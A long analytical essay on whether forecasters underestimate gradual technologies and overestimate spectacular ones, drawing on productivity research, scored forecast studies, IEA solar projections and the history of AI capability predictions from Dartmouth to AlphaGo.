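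A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made a similar mistake about the jet engine. In 1940 it concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would be impractical because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Jet aircraft were a fairly dramatic technology and easy to picture, yet the committee greatly underestimated them.

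Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that he deliberately chose important innovations, a choice that favours examples of underestimation. But he also describes an overestimated technology, communications satellites, which had excellent prospects until the 1980s, when optical fibre unexpectedly took much of their market.

A forecast that counts only known uses will tend to be too low for a technology that succeeds, because people discover other uses later. But a forecaster who overlooks the delay caused by a missing complement will predict the effect too early. Baran's panel made both mistakes about home information services.

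The economic historian Paul David studied such a delay in American factories. According to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David noted in a 1990 article that around 1900, two decades after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine, through long rotating shafts and belts. At first many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter single-storey buildings. But to do this they had to redesign the factory and learn how to run it. Owners whose old buildings were still sound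 had good reason to wait, so the early adopters were mostly new or fast-growing industries such as tobacco, fabricated metals and electrical machinery.

By Rosenberg's figures, the share of American factories using electric power rose from 25% in 1910 to 75% in 1930. The odds that a factory used it rose ninefold, doubling about every six years, compared with every year in the example above. Electrification began to show up clearly in productivity only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first commercial dynamos.

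David's *Computer and Dynamo* uses the dynamo's history to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. If computers were like dynamos, the gains would come once firms had reorganised. David later defended the comparison against sceptics who thought electrification and computerisation had little in common. American productivity growth did rise from about 1995, but it slowed again after about 2004. One earlier technology can show that a forty-year delay is possible, but it is not enough to predict how long the next delay will be or whether a payoff will follow.

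### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) model this history in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They argue that getting the benefits of a general-purpose technology takes a great deal of *complementary investment* in things such as training, new business processes and reorganised work. Much of this investment is intangible, so national accounts record it poorly or not at all. The resulting error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, in the shape of a J.

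An invented firm shows the steps. It has 100 staff, who make goods worth $10 million a year.

1. The firm buys computers and takes ten people off production to redesign how everyone works. Output falls to $9 million.
2. Statisticians see the same number of staff, more equipment and fewer goods, so they record a fall in productivity. They don't count the new way of working, although the firm has just spent ten people's time on it.
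3. The ten people return to production, and the improved process lets the 100 staff make goods worth $11 million.
4. Statisticians now record a 22% rise in output. Part of it is really a return on the earlier redesign, but because they never counted that investment, they credit all of it to productivity.

If the firm keeps investing in new processes at a steady rate, the two errors eventually cancel out. Output rises by 10% between the first year and the last. Someone who judged the computers in the second year would have called them a waste of money, and someone who assumed the later jump would continue would expect far too much from them.

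Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated the hidden investment from share prices. When a firm's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they infer that it has built something the accounts leave out. They applied this method to software, computer hardware and research, and calculated that American total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it) was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The effect of AI was still small but growing.

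The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, which they didn't during the dot-com boom. A high share price can also reflect a monopoly. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues acknowledge rival explanations for slow productivity growth, including that the new technologies have less to offer than people hoped.

The J-curve model explains why a valuable technology might look disappointing for years, but forecasters can't treat early disappointment as a sign of later success. Viewtron's early losses would have looked much like the bottom of a J-curve, and no recovery followed.

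### Frictions and separate experiments

David and Brynjolfsson's team write mostly about investment inside firms. In his column for Digitopoly, Shane Greenstein adds obstacles to adoption that engineers rarely see in the laboratory, such as purchasing departments, compatibility checks, training budgets and employees who like their existing routines. Greenstein thinks early forecasts usually get the technology right but are too optimistic because they leave out these obstacles.

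He gives the example of VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind help with diagnosis, but the coloured overlay on the image persuaded them to buy, because they could show it to patients, who often leave with a diagnosis and never come back for the filling. The company learned this from dentists and changed its design. An outside forecaster who had tested only the software's accuracy would have missed the feature that led dentists to buy it.

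Greenstein explains the long-run error differently. After 1995, hundreds of thousands of firms and users experimented on the internet at the same time. They copied what worked, dropped what didn't and built on one another's products, while legal rules and customers' expectations also changed. Nobody could have designed the result, because no one person or firm had the necessary knowledge. Greenstein concludes that both errors come from concentrating on the technology and neglecting the economy around it.

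The history of the multimedia encyclopedia Encarta suggests how different the two errors are. Its designers watched shoppers and found that a parent would look at the product for at most three minutes, so they filled it with pictures and sounds that would attract attention in a shop. This solved the problem of parents' limited attention, and Encarta sold well. But studying shoppers did not help the designers foresee Wikipedia, which volunteers wrote without pay. Microsoft discontinued Encarta in 2009.

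Greenstein's account fits Amara's law better than it fits the claim about subtle and dramatic technologies, because purchasing rules and habits would slow down flying cars too. The second half of his argument does favour subtle technologies, since thousands of people can experiment with a website but very few with a space station. Still, he chose examples that overcame their frictions. Videotex and interactive television faced similar frictions and never recovered, so a forecaster can't assume that early trouble is only a delay.

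In a 1994 talk reported in Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*, Rosenberg said this same uncertainty was one reason venture capitalists spread their money over many companies. They can then profit from a success without having predicted which company would succeed.

### Vivid images and inferior products

Harford's explanation, that people jump to the most magical technology they can think of, resembles what psychologists call *availability*, the habit of judging how likely or important something is by how easily it comes to mind. In *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, Morais cites Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 research on how people tend to overestimate memorable but rare events, such as tragedies. A Moon base is easier to picture than a gradual fall in the price of data transmission. Availability would therefore lead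 forecasters to overestimate dramatic technologies and overlook subtle ones, which fits the two-part claim.

This explanation fits the claim better than any so far, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from people judging how common accidents are, which is different from predicting the date of an invention forty years ahead. Morais also discusses how far such findings depend on the methods psychologists use. Among the 1960s forecasts, Kahn and Wiener's list includes both hibernation and pervasive business computing, so vivid ideas hadn't kept dull ones off the list. RAND asked experts for breakthroughs, which gives the explanation some support, because an expert answering that request would naturally think of fusion before faster paperwork.

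Some evidence suggests that how people judge growth depends on what is growing. *Exponential growth estimations and cognitive biases* reports three experiments with 2,836 people, in which estimates differed according to whether the numbers described coronavirus infections or recoveries. Arithmetic alone can't explain this difference. Perhaps people would also judge the spread of robots and accounting software differently, even if the figures were identical.

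Availability can also distort memories of forecasts. People repeat failed predictions of flying cars because they make good pictures and jokes, but hardly anyone repeats a failed prediction about library automation. If critics judge forecasters' record by the examples that come to mind, they will find that forecasters overrated spectacular things, whatever the forecasters wrote. Availability may therefore cause the bias, but it may also lead critics to see a bias that isn't there.

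Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, offered a different reason why people overlook modest technologies. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) he asked why well-run companies lose to products that are worse than their own. His main case was the disk drive. Makers of large drives listened to their best customers, who wanted more capacity. Smaller drives held less and cost more per megabyte, so they appealed only to makers of desktop computers, then a small market with low profits. Established firms sensibly invested elsewhere. But the small drives improved faster than customers' needs grew, and once they were good enough, customers switched.

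Rosenberg describes something similar among mainframe makers, who dismissed the personal computer as a "hacker's toy". Western Union declined to buy Bell's telephone patent for $100,000 in the 1870s. Established technologies also often improve when a rival appears, which makes the newcomer easier to dismiss. Builders of sailing ships made some of their greatest advances between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships arrived, and cut the crew a ship needed by two-thirds.

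Christensen's explanation predicts that people will underestimate cheap products that start out inferior, and many subtle technologies fit that description. But it applies mainly to managers with an existing business to protect, which the forecasters at RAND and the Hudson Institute did not have. It is also an unreliable guide to which products will succeed. In 2007 Christensen told *BusinessWeek* that the iPhone had a limited chance of success, because he saw it as a better phone entering a market full of strong phone makers. But many people came to use it in place of a laptop, so he had compared it with the wrong product.

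### Energy, cost and flying cars

The causes so far mostly concern underestimation. Flying cars, which forecasters overestimated, need a separate explanation. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall's explanation is energy. He says the energy available to each American grew by about 2% a year from George Washington's time until the 1970s, then stopped growing. Futurists of the 1950s and 1960s assumed the trend would continue. Another fifty years of it would have given each person about 2.7 times as much energy.

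Hall argues that energy constraints explain which of the futurists' predictions failed. He sees a stark pattern in the failures, which were predictions about technologies that needed a lot of energy. If futurists had simply been bad at their job, their hits and misses should look random. Hall thinks computing advanced faster because money and talent moved into it from fields where energy had become a constraint.

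Hall doesn't think engineering was the obstacle to flying cars. Pitcairn Aviation built an autogyro in 1933 that could land vertically, fold its rotor blades and drive to a garage. Hall learned to fly an aeroplane and a gyroplane to see how hard it was, and became fairly confident that a substantial fraction of people could fly. He blames a culture that became hostile to energy, above all nuclear power. *There was no great stagnation* (Works in Progress, 2022), a reply to his book, notes that he also blames regulation for grounding attempts to build flying cars.

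That reply objects to Hall's larger story of decline, arguing that gross domestic product, the usual measure of an economy's output, misses much of the benefit of digital technology. A streaming subscription gives people far more music than they once bought on disc, yet it can show up as a fall in spending. The essay cites experiments in which Erik Brynjolfsson and others offered people money to give up online services. On average, people wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year. If those figures are even roughly right, progress since the 1970s has been much greater than Hall allows. But the objection doesn't affect his point about flying cars, and the essay accepts that growth has slowed in other important areas.

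Failed predictions that had little to do with energy are a bigger problem for Hall's argument. More electricity wouldn't have supplied the biological knowledge needed for general immunisation or human hibernation. Hall also judged the pattern after the outcomes were known. It isn't clear whether flat energy use held back new machines or whether people used less energy because nobody was selling machines they wanted. The 1970s rise in oil prices is a simpler explanation for the flat energy use than a change in the national character.

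Hall himself considers air traffic control a bigger challenge than building the vehicle. The United States has about 200,000 aeroplanes and close to 300 million cars, so mass flying would require an entirely new control system. Such a system is a missing complement of the kind Rosenberg describes, and cheap energy wouldn't provide it.

High costs can keep a technology from spreading even when it works well. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades, but Rosenberg calls it a financial disaster as well as a spectacular success in flight. It cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. A forecaster in the 1960s who expected supersonic travel to become widespread would have been right that the airliners could be built, but would have overestimated how many people would fly in them.

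Large projects are also fragile because many things have to go right together. Suppose a space colony needs five things: cheap launches, a working design, steady funding, legal permission and people willing to live there. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Now suppose twenty firms try to sell something useful over a network, and each has only a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, as the dot-com crash showed, so the second figure is too high, but the network still needs only one firm to succeed, while the colony needs all five conditions.

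Morais cites Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people can judge two events happening together to be more likely than one of them alone, although the combination can never be more likely. Each detail in a vivid forecast makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. O'Neill's article specified the size of the cylinders, the population and the source of the building materials. A 1974 forecast that "some firm will find a profitable use for spare computers" would have been far safer, but less vivid.

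Unlike growth bias or friction, this reasoning gives one cause for underestimating steady growth and another for overestimating spectacular projects. It also allows for exceptions such as the Moon landing, which already had money, engineers and a deadline when RAND's panel forecast its date.

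## Is there a general bias? Evidence from scored forecasts

All these explanations assume that forecasters overestimate technologies like moon bases and underestimate ones like networks. Much of the evidence comes from people who already knew which technologies had succeeded. A few researchers have instead scored large collections of old, mostly forgotten forecasts. They found no general tendency to predict too early or too late, but their methods would have missed many underestimates.

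### Wise, Fye and Mullins

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the subject of the prediction didn't help. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. If these forecasters had usually underestimated change, one would expect their predictions of no change to have failed more often.

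Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. That fits the history of online music and home information services, where the engineering was easier to foresee than how people would use it.

The US Defense Department funded a later study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and subject, affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the data did not show why.

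Fye's team also found that forecasters overestimated how long an event would take to happen as often as they underestimated it. Carie Mullins, a member of the team, extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *brycetech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026), the first project had verified 310 forecasts. For the extension, Mullins collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them.

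Timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened, so the even split between early and late is weaker evidence against a bias than it seems. Mullins's 2018 study of long-term forecasts, which covers population, energy and the economy as well as technology, gives enough detail to show how much this matters. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. A negative error means that events came earlier than forecast.

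| Method | Forecasts | Events that happened | Average error of those (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | 58 | 19 | −6.3 |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 64 | −0.8 |
| Models | 107 | 63 | −1.4 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | −0.4 |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 | +0.6 |

Across all the methods, 236 of the 423 forecasts have a signed error, and those forecasts were about one year early on average. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study. Its experts were too cautious by six years about the events that happened, but 39 of their 58 events hadn't happened, so they were too optimistic overall.

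Even the six years are doubtful, because Mullins's researchers sometimes couldn't tell what RAND had meant. For example, the panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The researchers assumed they were misreading such forecasts.

Mullins concluded that every method beat a random guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Her test doesn't support that conclusion for the expert panels, which succeeded 17% of the time. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being better than guessing. The evidence is much stronger for quantitative trends, which succeeded 49% of the time.

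The documents also differed in ways largely unrelated to how spectacular their subjects were. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which used quantitative trends, had a success rate of 68%, the highest of any document with more than seven verified forecasts. But many forecasts about space are fairly dull. One from 1975 in Mullins's data was that a network of relay satellites would handle data at gigabit rates by 2000. Success with such forecasts is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of Mars landings.

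### Military technology

Military forecasts scored much higher in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a report, a magazine article and a thriller. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

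Forecasts about gathering and handling information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The lowest category, at 0.50, was weapons fired at targets in direct view, which included lasers and electromagnetic guns. Albright had found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with the 14% success rate that Fye's team found for forecasts more than ten years ahead, but the two teams scored forecasts differently. Fye's team required an event to happen close to the predicted date. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if a system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use anywhere by 2020, no matter how early. This standard tests forecasts of capability, and they chose it because a weapon's spread depends on politics and war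 as well as engineering.

Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) puts accuracy at 76% or better, but that figure measures only how reliable the forecasters' predictions were. The paper has no count of the technologies they missed, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps a far more profound limitation. They think failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one, since an enemy might build the missed technology. They still recommended long-term forecasting to NATO's research managers.

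### Why the records teach so little

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts. He gave seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge.
2. Even for precise ones, the facts needed to check them may be missing.
3. Forecasters rarely say how confident they are.
4. There is usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody knows how hard the forecasts were.
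5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since few expected anyone to check.
6. Hardly any study can show what made some forecasts better than others.
7. The forecasts that people need today may be of a different kind.

The first reason is especially damaging for subtle technologies. In 1964 RAND's experts predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A critic can score the forecast as early, late or correct by choosing a threshold. Signed errors in years are well defined for dramatic technologies, such as a landing on Mars, but for subtle ones they depend partly on how the judge defines the prediction's terms.

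Success rates are hard to compare because some forecasts are easier to get right by chance than others. Kott and Perconti mention a 1981 panel that considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. The panel was right about 13, or 72%, but tossing a coin would have got about nine right, whereas a guess at the exact year of an invention would almost always be wrong.

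### Solar power

Annual forecasts of a measured quantity avoid most of these problems. Those for solar power contain the best-documented underestimate of any technology that spreads gradually. People install solar panels one roof or field at a time, and the panels get slightly cheaper every year.

In 2018 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in its main scenario that annual solar installations would fall to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By the IEA's count, the world added 605 GW in 2025, nearly seven times as much (pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* gives a higher figure from the industry group SolarPower Europe. Some statistics count the direct current that panels can produce and others the alternating current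 that reaches the grid, but this difference is too small to explain the gap between the projection and the result.

Hoekstra's chart shows that the agency had made similar forecasts for years. Koomey notes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest data but kept the same flat trend. Its main scenario wasn't quite a prediction because it was conditional on government policies, but this is a partial excuse at best, since commercial forecasters were also too low. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024 (PV Tech's *iea may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*). SolarPower Europe's figures imply that about 595 GW was installed in 2024.

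According to a review of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine also reported, its forecasts were largely accurate for total energy demand but far too low for solar. Total demand is easier to forecast because it changes slowly. Still, the contrast suggests that the agency's analysts had a specific problem with fast compound growth.

Costs also fell faster than many people expected. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) describes many projections as still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that simple trend models forecast the costs of energy technologies better than experts did.

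One such model is the *experience curve*, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost after growth = starting cost × (1 − L)^(number of doublings)

Suppose the learning rate, L, is 20% and the world starts with 500 GW of solar panels, about the real total at the end of 2018. If it adds 100 GW a year for seven years, the total reaches 1,200 GW, which is 1.26 doublings, and the cost falls by 25%. The real total at the end of 2025 was 2,900 GW, according to de l'Epine (2026), or 2.54 doublings, which would cut the cost by 43%. A forecaster who knew the exact learning rate could therefore still predict much too high a cost by underestimating installations. The high predicted cost would then seem to justify the low forecast of installations.

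Experience curves also have limits. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, shows that reasonable versions of the model can give very different costs with the same learning rate. The results depend, for instance, on whether factories in one country learn from those in another. New technologies also have too little production history to fit a curve. In the method described in the geothermal study, experts instead rate how complex and customised a design is, and researchers infer the learning rate from those ratings. Experts seem to judge such features better than future costs.

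### The slowdown of 2026

In 2026, solar forecasts were too high. In October 2025, the IEA had already lowered its outlook for the rest of the decade, expecting installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). It now expects 547 GW in 2026, down from a revised 634 GW in 2025 (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026). That 14% fall would be the first in more than a decade.

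In December 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF had also forecast a decline, but China slowed more than it expected (*BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026*, 2026). Its forecast for 2026 fell from 649 GW in August to 556 GW by the end of November. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) calls this the firm's third downgrade of the year. China had made solar producers sell their power at market prices, which are far lower than their previous payments. Several other countries now have more midday solar power than they can use.

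The August forecast was about 17% too high if the latest estimate is right. That error is much smaller than Wood Mackenzie's, but the August forecast was for the current year, while Wood Mackenzie was forecasting five years ahead.

Both organisations expect growth to resume in 2027. The IEA forecasts 632 GW for 2030, almost exactly the 2025 figure, so it is again predicting a roughly flat line. This time it may be right, because GreentechLead reports that growth slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, as happens when an S-curve approaches its steepest point.

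On a logistic curve, annual additions peak when the total reaches half the ceiling. If annual solar additions peaked in 2025, the ceiling would be about 5,800 GW. But the IEA expects 3,600 GW of additions between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026), which would take the total to about 6,500 GW. The IEA is therefore forecasting a long plateau in annual additions during years when a logistic curve would have them falling.

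By contrast, the IEA cut its growth outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter in 2025 because of policy changes, supply bottlenecks and rising costs (IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*). Critics of energy forecasts mention solar far more often, partly because the error in solar forecasts was so large.

### How choosing winners creates a bias

People usually find examples of dramatic technologies in old forecasts, which include many ideas that never worked. They find subtle ones among the technologies they use today, so they see only the successes.

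Suppose that in 1990 there were 1,000 obscure technologies, of which ten would become huge. A forecaster can't tell which ten, so gives each a 1% chance. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because they expected ten successes and there were ten. But someone who looks back at only the ten winners will see that the forecaster gave each a 1% chance, and will conclude that forecasters badly underestimate obscure technologies.

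The errors cancel only when the losers are included. Each winner beat its forecast by 0.99 and each loser fell short by 0.01:

10 × 0.99 − 990 × 0.01 = 0

The same is true of sales forecasts. If each winner reaches $500 billion in sales and the losers reach nothing, the correct average forecast is $5 billion per technology. Every winner then exceeds its forecast a hundredfold, even though the forecast for the whole group was right. If the forecaster lists only technologies with at least an even chance of success, none of the thousand will appear, and the critic can also say that the forecaster missed every winner.

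A second forecaster who gave each technology a 0.1% chance would expect only one success, and so would underestimate the group. A critic who studies only the technologies that succeeded will see that both forecasters gave them very low chances, but can't tell which forecaster was biased. Funk's eight missed successes are weak evidence of bias for the same reason.

The opposite happens with dramatic technologies. Suppose a forecaster gives ten spectacular projects a 50% chance each, and five succeed. A book of funny old predictions will include only the five failures, so the forecaster will look gullible.

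To correct for this, a researcher would have to include subtle technologies that spread for a while and stayed small, and part of the problem is that these are hard to remember. Sony's MiniDisc found buyers in the 1990s but never replaced the compact disc. Mobile operators built networks using WiMAX, a standard for wireless internet access, then abandoned it for a rival standard. RSS, which collects new articles from many websites in one place, still distributes podcasts, but few people now use it to read the news. A forecaster who ignored all three would have lost little, but forecasters rarely get credit for being right to ignore a technology.

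Critics can also find a correct prediction of almost any invention if they search widely enough. In *Futurism's Track Record*, an online discussion, one reader complained that futurists had failed to predict home computers and the web. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story. A third pointed out that pulp magazines published so many science fiction stories that one will fit almost any invention.

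Some of the most popular examples of underestimation may not be real forecasts. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of it. The most likely origin is a remark by his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine from a sales trip and had come back with 18. That estimate was too low, but it covered only the first orders for one model.

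McKinsey reportedly told AT&T in the early 1980s that there would be only about 900,000 mobile phones by 2000. The story seems to rest on later press accounts, particularly a 1999 article in *The Economist*, and versions differ on whether the figure was for the United States or the world. McKinsey may well have made such a forecast, but without the original report nobody can check what McKinsey counted or assumed.

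### Assuming exponential growth everywhere

A forecaster who has read about solar power might assume exponential growth in everything. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made roughly that assumption, and Luu found that only 7% of his predictions on a Wikipedia list had come true. An article about Kurzweil had cited the same list as evidence of an 86% success rate. Some of that difference must come from how strictly each judge read the predictions, but Luu also explains in detail where Kurzweil's method went wrong.

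In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year annually. At that rate, people would, on average, never run out of years to live. But Luu found that the real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. To reach one year within the decade, the American rate had to grow fivefold, rather than double as Kurzweil's figure implied. Life expectancy had historically risen in a nearly straight line, which was starting to flatten. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

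Kurzweil made a similar mistake with computer chips, where growth really was exponential. He expected the growth rate itself to keep rising. He knew about S-curves, but assumed that whenever one technology reached its ceiling, another would take over. According to Luu, engineers at the time widely expected the recent burst of progress to end, and university courses explained why.

The physicist Michio Kaku, who also relied on exponential progress, scored 3%. The IEA and Kurzweil made opposite errors, largely because each kept using one shape of curve after it stopped fitting the data. The forecasters who did best in Luu's review mostly knew their subjects in depth. One exception was the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100% largely by making conservative predictions and betting against people who made rash ones.

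### What remains of the claim

None of these studies shows that forecasters generally underestimate subtle technologies, but they don't rule it out, because none of them sorted forecasts into subtle and dramatic. In three collections, forecasts about computers and information came true more often than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters overlook these technologies. Forecasters may still have foreseen the technologies but underestimated how far they would spread, which most of these studies did not measure.

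The claim that forecasters overestimate dramatic technologies has somewhat better support. Many predicted events never happened, and forecasts about physical technologies did worse than forecasts about informational ones. But many of the failed predictions were undramatic, and forecasters were right about some spectacular events.

The claim is best supported for growth rates. When a technology is already spreading and its cost falls as production rises, forecasters can underestimate its growth for years, even with good data. Solar power is an example, but people study it partly because the forecasts were so wrong, so it can't show how often this happens. Researchers could find out by scoring the forecasts for every technology in the IEA's outlooks, including those that fell short of their forecasts.

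## Forecasts of AI capabilities since 1956

From the 1950s to the early 2010s, AI researchers who put dates on their predictions were nearly always too early. Since then, machines have passed several well-defined tests years before most forecasters expected. Both sets of forecasts were about machines doing intellectual work, so the type of technology can't explain why the errors ran in opposite directions.

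### Simon, Minsky and their critics

AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers, who included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, thought that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language.

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a conference that he and his colleague Allen Newell expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and another would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue first beat a reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after the forecast's deadline.

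Simon and Newell had some grounds for optimism, since their own program had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. But Simon went much further in 1965, writing that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later denied having said it. RAND's panel was more cautious, with a median forecast of 1990 for a machine that scored above 150 on an IQ test.

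The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these forecasts in a 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He saw that researchers in translation, game playing and problem solving had succeeded quickly with simple cases and then stalled. He argued that people rely on context and on a sense of what matters, which nobody had managed to write down as rules. Dreyfus was right about the next two decades, but his view of chess held up less well. He had mocked the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 he lost a game to one at MIT.

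In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and found that none of it had produced the impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the *combinatorial explosion*, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves to choose from, so a program that looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, faces about 1.5 million sequences, and one that looks ten moves ahead faces about 2.8 quadrillion. Methods that worked on small problems did not work on large ones. Government support for the research in Britain shrank after his report. Lighthill described the obstacle correctly, but faster chips and programs that discarded unpromising moves early eventually got around it in chess.

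### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another so much that most of them had to be wrong, and the most common prediction, whatever the year, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. That finding is still widely repeated, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a mistake in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. Their database therefore doesn't show that expertise is useless for predicting AI.

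*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases in detail, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's criticism. It concludes that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

The record of failed dates for general AI is also biased, because until general AI arrives, predictions can be shown to be too early but not too late. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred researchers each predicted a different year from 1980 to 2079, and that general AI will arrive in 2030. By the end of 2025, 46 of the predictions would have expired, all of them too early. Of the full hundred, 50 would turn out to be too early, 49 too late and one correct.

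Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has the same slant. Of its 23 dated claims about AI and automation, each made by a different person between 1950 and 2025, all but one were too optimistic. A list of missed deadlines will rarely include someone who expected a task to take until 2050 when a machine did it in 2025, so it can't show whether overestimates were more common than underestimates.

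### Driverless cars and radiologists

Forecasts about automated driving have erred in both directions. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to reduce to rules. Six years later, Google revealed that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over.

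Many forecasters then became too optimistic about self-driving cars. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of Phoenix. By spring 2025 it was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week. Brin was about three years too early in predicting the capability, while Zimmer and Musk were much further off in predicting mass adoption.

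In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI has since become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of such products. But in 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, choose which scans to do and take legal responsibility for the result, so the number hospitals need depends on more than how well AI reads images.

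### Surveys of AI researchers

By then, forecasters had begun to underestimate computers' progress at games rather than overestimate it. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer would need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016.

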